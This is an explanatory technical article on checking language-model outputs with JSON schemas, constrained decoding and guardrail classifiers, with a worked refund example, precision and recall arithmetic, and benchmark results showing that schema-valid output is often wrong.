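# Validating language model outputs with schemas and guardrail classifiers, and reading block rates

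## Where output checks sit and the terms used to judge them

Output validation means checking a language model's response before a person reads it or a program acts on it. A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The software that runs the model picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The response is the text added before the model produces an end marker or the software reaches a length limit.

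Nothing in this loop compares the text with a company's records, its rules or the format the next program expects. Training makes well-formed and acceptable responses more likely but not certain, and because sampling is random, the same request can produce a good response once and a bad one the next time. A person may notice a bad response, but a program that receives one will carry it out unless something stops it.

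An online shop might use a customer-service assistant to answer complaints and issue refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. A single response from the assistant can do harm in two ways, because the customer reads the message and the payment system acts on the refund amount. An output validator is any check the shop runs on the response before it reaches the customer or the payment system. A schema specifies the form the output must take. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that scores the text for harm or policy violations.

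### Model output as untrusted input

Output checks are also a security measure. Anyone who writes the prompt, or a web page or email that the model reads, can influence what the model produces. Model output therefore needs the same caution as text typed into a web form, which developers don't pass straight to a database because it may contain database commands. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance for software, defines the problem as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before it reaches other components. It advises developers to treat the model "as any other user". Its examples include a server that runs a response as a system command and a browser that executes JavaScript from a response. In another, a user asks a chat assistant for a query that deletes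 every table in a database, and the application runs the query without checking it.

Improper output handling fell from fifth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks to tenth in the August 2026 edition. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review of the list, the revision also widened the category to cover programs that automatically fetch links in a response, which an attacker can use to carry data out. The lower rank is weak evidence about how much damage the weakness does, because practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight in the ranking and recorded incidents one quarter. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead work on the list, found in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that votes and incidents together could not separate the last four risks from one another.

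OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means placing too much trust in output that may be false or unsuitable, so a refund of the wrong size is not in itself improper output handling. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is broader and covers any product that fails to validate generated output against its security, content or privacy policy.

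### JSON and JSON Schema

The payment system needs an order number and an amount in known places, which free prose does not provide. Most software exchanges such data in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, describes as lightweight and independent of any programming language. A JSON object is a set of named values between braces. Suppose that a customer writes in about a cracked kettle and the assistant produces this:

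```json
{
  "order_id": "A-1047",
  "refund": 480.00,
  "message": "We are sorry that your kettle arrived cracked. Your refund is on its way."
}
```

JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON documents a program will accept. A schema for the refund assistant needs three fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "refund": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
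    "message": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "refund", "message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In the refund schema, `properties` gives each field its type, `required` makes all three fields compulsory, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out any others. An empty schema would accept any JSON. JSON Schema's tutorial, *Get started*, uses `exclusiveMinimum` to require a product's price to be above zero. The refund schema uses `minimum` instead, which allows a refund of zero, so the assistant can answer a complaint without granting any money.

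A schema validator compares a document with a schema and accepts or rejects it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires the result to depend only on the schema and the input, and leaves checks against outside data to a separate mechanism. In the kettle example, the customer paid 48.00, but the response fits the schema because 480.00 is a number and is not negative. The developer could add a `maximum`, but the right maximum differs from order to order and is stored in the shop's database, which the validator can't consult.

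The version of JSON Schema in general use, 2020-12, dates from 2020. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has never issued JSON Schema as a standard. *JSON Schema (jsonschema)*, the charter of the IETF working group, sets May 2027 as the date for requesting publication.

### One response through the pipeline

As the model generates the kettle response, the shop's software uses a token mask at each step to rule out every token that would break the schema's format. This method, called schema-constrained generation, ensures that the refund field holds a number and that no preamble comes before the opening brace. It does not check whether the number is right, so 480 passes as easily as 48.

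Parsing turns the string into a data structure, and a schema validator then checks that structure against the schema. These steps are still useful after constrained generation because they catch responses cut off by the length limit and responses from a backup model connected without the constraint. A response has schema validity if it parses and fits the schema, whether or not its values are correct.

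The content check stops the refund of 480. Ordinary code looks up order A-1047 and checks that it exists, that it belongs to the logged-in customer, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. Such code is exact and fast, but it covers only the rules that somebody wrote. If the model had put 48.00 in the refund field but promised 480 in the message, a check on the refund field alone would have found nothing wrong. A string of database commands in the order number field would also have the right type, and the lookup could run them. OWASP recommends parameterized queries, which treat such text as data and never execute it.

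The guardrail classifier scores the message, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. An insult, another customer's home address or advice to repair the kettle while it is plugged in might get a high score. A false promise of 480 probably would not, because a classifier that receives only the text has no order record to compare it with. Classifiers also make errors on the material they are meant to detect. Classifiers usually run late in the pipeline because they are slower. Bhavsar's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, an explainer from the software company Splunk, lists times of under 5 milliseconds for fixed rules, 15 to 50 for trained classifiers and 25 to 150 for small language models that act as judges.

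The program then acts on the validator's verdict. A flag means that the validator judged the response unacceptable, but the program need not block, or withhold, every flagged response. Bhavsar's alternatives are to rewrite the response, redact part of it or send it to a human reviewer. In the kettle example, the shop might ask the model to try again or hand the case to an employee. OpenAI advises handing high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. The payment system has to wait for the verdict because a block can't recover money already sent. If the validator passes a harmful message, this stage can't correct the mistake because the program has no flag to act on.

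The last step is to write a log entry. Bhavsar recommends recording the decision, the score, the threshold and the detector version. Logging doesn't prevent failures as they happen, but it lets the shop find out later why the kettle refund failed. If the log also covers responses that passed, a reviewer can check them for harm that the validators missed.

### Checks at other points, and refusals

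Most of these checks run on a finished response. Schema-constrained generation runs while the model is still producing text, and so do some classifiers. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* lists one that moderates a response token by token as it streams. A check during generation can stop a harmful answer after its first sentence, but it has only the beginning of the text, and the end of a sentence can reverse the meaning of its start. A check on the finished response has the whole text but makes the customer wait. If a chat window displays words as they arrive, this check comes too late to withhold what the customer has already read.

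Input checks examine the customer's request and any documents the application retrieves for it. They can stop an attack before the model runs, such as prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in the input to override the developer's. But a harmless input can still lead to a bad output. The kettle complaint contained nothing suspicious, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that a model can leak private data with no attacker involved. MITRE observes that developers may rely on input filtering and the model's own training because they overestimate how well these work.

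A classifier that receives only the response cannot determine whether "Yes, that will work" is harmless or dangerous, because that depends on the question. Some classifiers in the Mozilla.ai catalogue therefore score the request and the response as a pair.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. In the refund schema, it would appear as a refund of zero and a polite message. No validator causes a refusal, and it passes through the pipeline like any other response. An operator who counts refusals as blocks therefore attributes the effect of the model's training to the validators. Several classifiers in the catalogue report harm in the request, harm in the response and refusal as three separate results, so the operator can distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered.

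### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A response can be harmful or acceptable under the policy, and the validator's verdict can be right or wrong, so there are four outcomes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shop runs its guardrail classifier on 1,000 responses, and people then read all of them and decide which were harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
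| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 16 are correct flags (true positives) and the 4 are misses (false negatives). The 49 are false alarms (false positives), and the remaining 931 are acceptable responses that the classifier rightly let through (true negatives). The following rates all come from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all responses that are in fact harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
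- Recall is the share of harmful responses that the validator flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the validator flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are in fact harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% sounds as if one flag in twenty were mistaken, when in this table three flags in four are. The two rates divide the same 49 false alarms by different totals, and acceptable responses are so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers the correct flags. Precision follows from the other rates:

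precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If prevalence rose to 20% while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would flag 160 harmful responses and 40 acceptable ones, for a precision of 80%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without knowing the prevalence in the vendor's test data.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. The classifier in the table is right 947 times in 1,000, but a validator that never flagged anything would be right 980 times, which meets the 98% accuracy that Bhavsar requires of guardrails. Lambros and Wilson use balanced accuracy for this reason. It averages the share of correct verdicts among harmful responses with the share among acceptable ones, and is 87.5% for the classifier in the table and 50% for the validator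 that never flags.

An overall rate can also obscure large differences between categories. Lambros and Wilson used three language models to sort security incident reports by type, then compared the results with a human reviewer's labels for 1,200 of the reports. Precision ranged from 93% for some types to 13% for another. The models were sorting reports rather than screening responses, but a guardrail classifier with several harm categories can be just as uneven. A team that cares most about leaked addresses therefore needs the results for that category.

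In live operation the shop has only the bottom row of the table, 65 responses flagged and 935 passed. From these it can calculate the block rate, which is 6.5% if every flag leads to a block. Prevalence, recall, the false-positive rate and precision all require someone to determine which responses were harmful, including, for recall, any among the 935 that passed.

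## How a schema constrains generation and what that costs

Schema-constrained generation, also called constrained decoding or structured output, enforces the form of a response while the model is writing it. An older method, still common, is to describe the schema in the prompt, validate the finished response and ask the model again if the response fails. Both methods can produce output in the right form, but they can make different answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether constrained generation makes a model's answers worse.

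### From schema to token mask

Before generation starts, a grammar engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. For the refund schema, the rules require an opening brace, the key `order_id`, a colon, a string, a comma, and so on to the closing brace. The engine then turns the rules into an automaton, a machine that reads text piece by piece and tracks what may come next. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states, which is enough for a flat pattern such as a date. JSON can nest objects to any depth, so some engines use a pushdown automaton, which adds a record to a stack when a brace opens and removes it when that brace closes.

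Generation then repeats a cycle for each token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The engine works out which tokens could come next and still allow a valid ending, and records this in a token mask. *Constrained Decoding*, the documentation for the widely used engine XGrammar, describes the mask as binary and as long as the vocabulary. The software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, then gives those tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. After the software samples a token, the engine advances the automaton by that token and computes the next mask.

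Suppose the refund assistant has just written `"refund": `. The mask allows tokens that begin with a digit and rules out a quotation mark, which would start a string. After `480`, another digit, a decimal point or a comma may follow. A single token can span more than one part of the grammar, such as the last digits of a number and the comma after it, so the engine has to check every character in a token, not just the first.

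This check accounts for much of the computation needed to constrain generation. A simple engine would run its parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Engines save time by doing part of the work in advance. For example, once an engine has rejected a token, it can also reject every longer token that begins with the same characters. Li and colleagues sort the possible states of the parser's stack into classes before generation and prepare a mask for each class, so the engine checks the stack only once per step. Their method computed masks for JSON schemas up to 30 times faster than earlier methods. The preparation is quick for simple grammars but can take a long time for complex ones.

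### The allowed mass

The allowed mass is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by this number:

probability after masking = model's probability / allowed mass

Suppose the shop also has the assistant rate each complaint, in a field that permits only "low" or "high", and that each rating is a single token. For one complaint the model computes these probabilities:

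| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.10 | 1/3 |
| high | 0.20 | 2/3 |
| moderate | 0.65 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

The allowed mass is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Dividing by it gives 0.10 / 0.30 = 1/3 for "low" and 0.20 / 0.30 = 2/3 for "high". The program receives a valid rating, most often "high", and nothing in it shows that the model put 70% of its probability on answers that the schema forbids. A developer who sees only the finished output might take the two-thirds for moderate confidence in "high", although the model gave that answer a probability of 0.20. Developers can detect the problem from the allowed mass, but only if the software records it during generation.

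Allowed mass can be low because of formatting, even when the model's answer is one of the available options. The model may have put most of its probability on "High" with a capital letter, or on a polite sentence before the JSON. The figure is therefore most informative at the position where the model chooses a value, and a developer should check which forbidden tokens had the probability. If "moderate" is often the most likely, the schema needs a third option. If the forbidden tokens are mostly variants of spelling or layout, the prompt needs to describe the format more clearly. XGrammar recommends describing the structure in the prompt as well as enforcing it, because the mask affects only sampling and doesn't change the model's own probabilities.

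### Validate and retry

An application can also get valid output without a mask by stating the schema in the prompt, parsing and validating the response, and sending any error back to the model with a request to try again. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), Amit Verma tested this loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each run had three stages, each with its own schema, and a stage that failed could retry up to three times. The schemas were written in Pydantic, a Python validation library.

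Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed validation. That average depends heavily on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 66.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5%. Retries repaired most of the failures, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages, but retrying required extra calls to the model. Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs and needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with three for a model that never failed.

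Three fifths of the failures were responses wrapped in a Markdown code fence, the backticks that mark the start and end of a block of code. A strict JSON parser rejects such a response at its first character. Removing the fence made only 48.0% of these responses valid, and most of the others also had a field that was too long. The error message reported only the parsing failure, so the model got no feedback on length until it had removed the fence. In all 24 stages that ran out of attempts, the first and last responses broke the same length limit. Amit Verma suggests removing the fence first and then reporting any remaining errors, but did not test whether this would reduce retries.

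Some failures came from limits set slightly too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote eight notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. Rechecking the same stored responses against a schema with looser limits reduced the model's failures from 28 to 10. A developer can avoid such failures by measuring how long responses usually are before setting a limit.

Output generated with a mask still needs validation and retries. For example, Pydantic can require a count in one field to equal the number of items in another. Amit Verma notes that JSON Schema cannot express such rules, so an engine cannot build them into a mask.

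Masking and retrying can also lead to different answers in longer outputs, because a mask accounts for whether a valid ending exists but not how probable it is. They agree in the rating example, where the answer is a single token. Retrying until the model writes "low" or "high" would also give "high" two thirds of the time, although it would take more than three attempts on average.

Suppose the only valid outputs are AA and BB. The model starts with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.01, and after B it always writes another B.

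| Output | One try without a mask | With a mask | Sampling until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| BB | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask allows both letters at the first step because each can begin a valid output. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the mask changes nothing and the model starts with A 90% of the time. After an initial A, the mask allows only A at the second step. The model gave that token a probability of 0.01, which renormalisation raises to 1, so the final output is AA 90% of the time.

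Retrying checks the whole output at once. AA has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and BB has a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Valid outputs have a combined probability of 0.109, so BB makes up 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, of them. The mask makes AA the usual output, even though the model writes it only 0.9% of the time without constraints.

A mask can also change the value a model writes in a field. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model about to write 89,000 in a number field. The mask blocks the comma but doesn't revise earlier tokens, so the model, already partway through the number, may continue to 890000.

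Retrying avoids this but takes about nine attempts on average in the AA and BB example. With a limit of four independent attempts, 63% of requests would end without valid output. In practice, the model receives the earlier error when it retries, so the attempts are not independent and may succeed more often.

### Engines and the schema features they support

Several open-source engines compute token masks. Outlines converts a JSON schema into regular expressions (text patterns) and runs them as finite-state automata. XGrammar uses pushdown automata. The Guidance library uses the llguidance engine, and llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has its own grammar module. None of them supports every feature of JSON Schema.

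Geng and colleagues measured the gaps with 8,950 schemas, most of them from real software projects. They counted a schema as accepted if the engine processed it without an error, and as covered if the model's output was then valid. The table shows both shares for simple schemas that describe function calls and for hard ones from GitHub, which have 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: covered | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: covered |
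|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The open-source engines ran with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI's service used the company's own model, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. For simple schemas, the choice of engine made little difference. For hard ones, even the best engine gave valid output for fewer than half. OpenAI rejected most of the hard schemas but gave valid output for every one it accepted. Outlines did badly mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit.

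An engine can fail by rejecting the schema with an error, forbidding output that the schema allows, or allowing output that the schema forbids. Geng and colleagues looked for each failure with the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups its cases into 45 categories of features. XGrammar reported errors in only 3 categories but let invalid output through in 38, while Guidance reported errors in 25 and let invalid output through in one. A developer sees an error as soon as the program runs, but an engine that is too permissive causes no visible trouble until the model produces something invalid. That is a good reason to check the engine's output with a schema validator.

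These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. The Guidance project, whose engine performed best, also hosts the benchmark's code, so a team choosing an engine should test current versions on its own schemas.

The effect on speed also depends on the engine. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without a mask, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp's grammar module, and 30 to 47 with Outlines. It took only 6 to 9 with Guidance, because Guidance skips ahead wherever the schema leaves one possible continuation. After `{"` in the refund schema, for example, the engine can add `order_id` without running the model for each token. In the book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) measured that JSON constraints slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in version 0.23 of vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

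### What providers' strict modes leave open

Companies that sell access to their models offer schema-constrained generation as a setting, often called strict mode. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit. Anthropic promises "No retries needed for schema violations" in its guide for the Claude models, also titled *Structured outputs*. Both companies also describe cases where the output may not fit the schema.

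A model may refuse on safety grounds. OpenAI's API returns the refusal in a separate field named `refusal`. In Anthropic's API, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response has the stop reason `refusal`. The response also has status code 200, which normally indicates success, so a program that checks only for failed requests will try to parse the refusal as data. If the model expresses a refusal within the schema, for example as a refund of zero, neither the `refusal` field nor the stop reason will show it.

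The other common exception is a response cut off by the token limit, so the application has to check the stop reason before parsing the text. OpenAI also tells developers to check whether a content filter interrupted the response.

Providers also enforce only part of JSON Schema, and they differ in how they handle the rest. OpenAI supports `minimum`, `maximum` and `pattern` on its standard models but not on fine-tuned ones, which customers have trained further on their own data. It requires every field to be compulsory and returns an error if the schema contains an unsupported feature. *Supported JSON Schema Features*, from dottxt, the company behind Outlines, describes the same error policy. By contrast, Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists keywords such as `maxLength` that the service does not enforce.

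Claude's strict mode does not support numerical or string-length limits, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries move unsupported limits from the schema to the field descriptions. The model can read these descriptions, but no mask enforces them. In the refund schema, `minimum: 0` would become advice, and the model could still write a negative refund. The shop would need to check the response against the original schema to catch it.

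Support for schema keywords changes over time. Geng and colleagues found in early 2025 that Gemini accepted only 8% of the easy GitHub schemas, but Google has since added support for more keywords (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*). Large schemas can still exceed a provider's limits. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 properties and 10 levels of nesting, while Databricks allows up to 64 keys.

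Strict mode also requires the model to fill in the fields when the input contains nothing to put in them. OpenAI warns that the model may then invent values, and suggests instructing it in the prompt to return empty ones. For this to work, the schema must allow an empty value, for example by accepting `null` as well as a string.

### The dispute over accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the dispute by reporting that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. Several later papers found a similar gap. The cause is disputed because switching to JSON often changes the prompt and the room for reasoning as well as adding a mask. Will Kurt of dottxt replied that poor prompts and badly designed schemas explained Tam and colleagues' result.

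Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and a JSON object with a reasoning field before the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that masking cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the allowed mass at that step. The probability of the complete correct answer is therefore

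P(correct with mask) = P(correct without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z₁ is the allowed mass before the first token of the correct answer, Z₂ the allowed mass before the second, and so on to the last token, T. No allowed mass is greater than 1, so their product isn't either, and dividing by it cannot make the probability smaller. If the mask removes some probability along the way, accuracy rises. If it removes none, accuracy stays the same.

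The proof holds under three conditions. The mask must allow the correct answer. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask. The comparison must be with a single unconstrained attempt, in which an answer the program can't extract counts as wrong.

The AA and BB example shows why the last condition matters. If BB is the correct answer, a single attempt is right 10% of the time with or without a mask, so the proof holds, but sampling until the output is valid would be right 92% of the time. If AA is correct, masking is right 90% of the time and retrying 8%. The proof therefore does not establish that masking is at least as good as validating and retrying, and neither method is always better.

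Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task the models had to join the last letters of four names. The researchers gave the masked and unmasked versions the same reasoning text and asked for the answer in JSON. Masking improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on six Qwen models, although for five of the six the results varied between prompts by more than the gain. The mask also required exactly four letters, so part of the gain came from information about the answer rather than the JSON format. The researchers used simple schemas and left tasks that combine long reasoning with complex formats to future work.

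Luv Verma reached a different conclusion after testing three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs for each condition:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing the schema lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The figure for gpt-oss-20b was noisier. Luv Verma attributes the loss to the mask and treats the size of the loss as a property of each model. But in tests by Geng and colleagues, masking raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same benchmark, so the loss must also depend on the schema, the prompt or the engine.

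One possible explanation is that the mask leaves the model less room to reason. A model that is only asked for JSON can work through the problem before it writes the first brace, but a mask prevents this. If the schema also has no field for reasoning, the reasoning differs between the two conditions and the proof does not apply. The cause remains uncertain because the book's chapter on the experiment does not list the schema's fields, and Qwen3-8B's 93.9% under the same schema would be surprising if the model could not reason at all.

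In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models with fewer than three billion parameters, which can run on a phone or laptop. Across five artificial tasks, enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid output from 61.5% to 100% but reduced the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON, which a program could not have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. That one-point drop is an average across models. On the same measure, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 12.6 points and SmolLM2-1.7B improved.

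Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt alone asked for JSON, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When a mask enforced the schema, all were again valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

Because the output was already valid, a mask that matched the schema exactly would have removed almost nothing, and with the same prompt it could hardly have changed the results. Something else probably differed. The prompts may not have been identical, or the engine may have forbidden some spacing or field order that the schema allows. Ray did not isolate the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the serving software, which suggests that engine details matter.

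The proof and the measured losses are compatible. An exact mask does no harm under matched conditions, but a production system may also use a different prompt, leave less room for reasoning or run an engine that departs from the schema. Luv Verma and Ray advise developers to measure accuracy with and without schema enforcement on the model they intend to use. The measurement should count correct answers and not just valid ones, because in the calendar test every output was valid but almost half of the correct entries were lost.

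### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A model computes each token from the text that comes before it, so reasoning can improve an answer only if the model writes the reasoning first. A schema that begins with the answer forces the model to write the answer before any reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues compare three ways to avoid this.

The simplest option is to put a reasoning field at the start of the schema. The refund assistant would write a few sentences about the order and the damage before the `refund` field, and the application would remove those sentences before showing the message to the customer. The response stays inside one JSON object, but the engine has to compute a mask for the reasoning as well.

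The second method uses two calls. The model first answers in ordinary text, and a second call, with a mask, converts that text into JSON. This leaves the reasoning unconstrained but nearly doubles the number of tokens. The third method uses a single call and switches the mask on when the model produces a token that marks the end of its reasoning. It added fewer than 15 tokens in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

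Separating reasoning from formatting often helps, but not always. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside JSON and 91.6% when it reasoned freely and a second step produced masked JSON. Qwen3-8B did better reasoning inside JSON, with 78.4% against 73.5%. Ray, who recommends separating the steps, tested three options on four small models. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a short explanation, and 40.7% when formatting came after the model had solved the problem. That comparison used only 20 examples for each type of task, so it is weaker evidence than Ray's main test.

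A reasoning field also has to come first in the output, but putting it first in the schema does not guarantee this. OpenAI keeps the schema's order. Anthropic writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer even if the schema lists it first. Developers can prevent this by making every field required. In an older test of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Castillo found that Google's Python library did not preserve the order at all (*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*).

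## Checking the content of output that fits its schema

The kettle refund fit its schema although it was ten times the price paid. Several benchmarks from 2026 measured how often models produce output that is valid but wrong. The rates varied widely by model and task, but in every benchmark schema validity was a poor guide to correctness.

### How often valid output is wrong

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a test in which a model turns a restaurant customer's message into a JSON order that software could execute. The menu has seven items with sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary tags. The 300 orders are divided equally into ten groups, including simple orders, requests for things the restaurant doesn't sell, and requests that conflict with an allergy or diet the customer has mentioned. The model must also set each order's status to accepted, needs clarification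 or rejected for safety.

Li ran every order through four open models in two modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. The prompt described the schema in both modes, and in one of them the provider also enforced it. An output counted as a semantic success only if the status, the items and the customer's dietary constraints all matched the answer key exactly. An unsafe acceptance was an order that the model accepted but that should not have gone to the kitchen.

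| Model | Schema | Schema validity | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | in prompt | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | in prompt | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | in prompt | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
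| Gemma-2-2B | in prompt | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcement made every output valid and reduced unsafe acceptances in the two smallest models, but it barely changed how many orders were right. The scoring is strict, since leaving out a default size counts as a failure. GPT-OSS 120B chose the right status in 98.7% of cases with enforcement, so nearly all its failures were errors of detail. Gemma's 41.7% understates the problem because it is a share of all 300 orders. Only 120 belonged to the four groups that the model should have stopped, and Li's results by category imply that Gemma accepted at least 117 of them.

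In one of these cases the customer wrote, "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." Gemma accepted the order. The output fit the schema because "accepted" is a permitted status and nothing in a schema connects a dish with an allergy. Code can find the conflict by comparing the allergens in each dish with the allergies listed in the order. But the model also writes that list, and if it omits the peanut allergy, the code misses the conflict. With enforcement, 4.7% of outputs failed to preserve a stated allergen correctly. A safer check also takes allergies from the customer's own message or account.

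OrderBench is synthetic and uses one prompt and a small menu, so its rates do not carry over to a real restaurant. Structured output is more often used to extract facts from documents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this task. It measured value accuracy, the share of values in the answer key that the output reproduced exactly. The best model reached 83.0% on 5,000 questions about text passages, 67.2% on 209 scanned documents and 23.7% on 115 meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so the lower scores don't reflect the models' ability to process images or audio.

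The paper reports that models with more than 97% schema compliance got 17% to 31% of values wrong on text, but its detailed results support a range of 17% to 25%. The 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which had 86% compliance. GPT-5.4 is a clearer example, because 99.9% of its responses fit the schema, yet 17.5% of values were wrong and fewer than half of its responses were entirely correct.

Exact matching exaggerates the problem somewhat. It marks "United States" wrong where the answer key has "American", and it penalises a list with the right items in a different order. The model that scored 23.7% on meetings scored 46.4% on a measure that gives partial credit. Other errors were real. For example, a model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" although the meeting's participants had settled on 15 to 35. The company that made the benchmark also ranks its own model in it.

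Manual checking found errors on a similar scale. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) took 100 outputs that fit their schemas, all extracted from web pages by GPT-5-nano. Three of the researchers compared every value with its page. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%) and edited 77 of the 100 outputs. Some changes only replaced paraphrases with the page's own words, as the rules required. But the researchers worked from the model's drafts, which makes it easier to leave a plausible error in place.

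Schema enforcement can correct some values as well as their form. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks and scored form and content separately. Enforcement brought every model to 100% schema validity. Without it, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as `"4.98"`. A token mask forced them to write numbers, and their content score on that task rose from 0 to 1.

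Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted this because the schema required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The content score checked only that the email had a body, not what the body contained. With only 14 tasks, these examples are more informative than the average scores.

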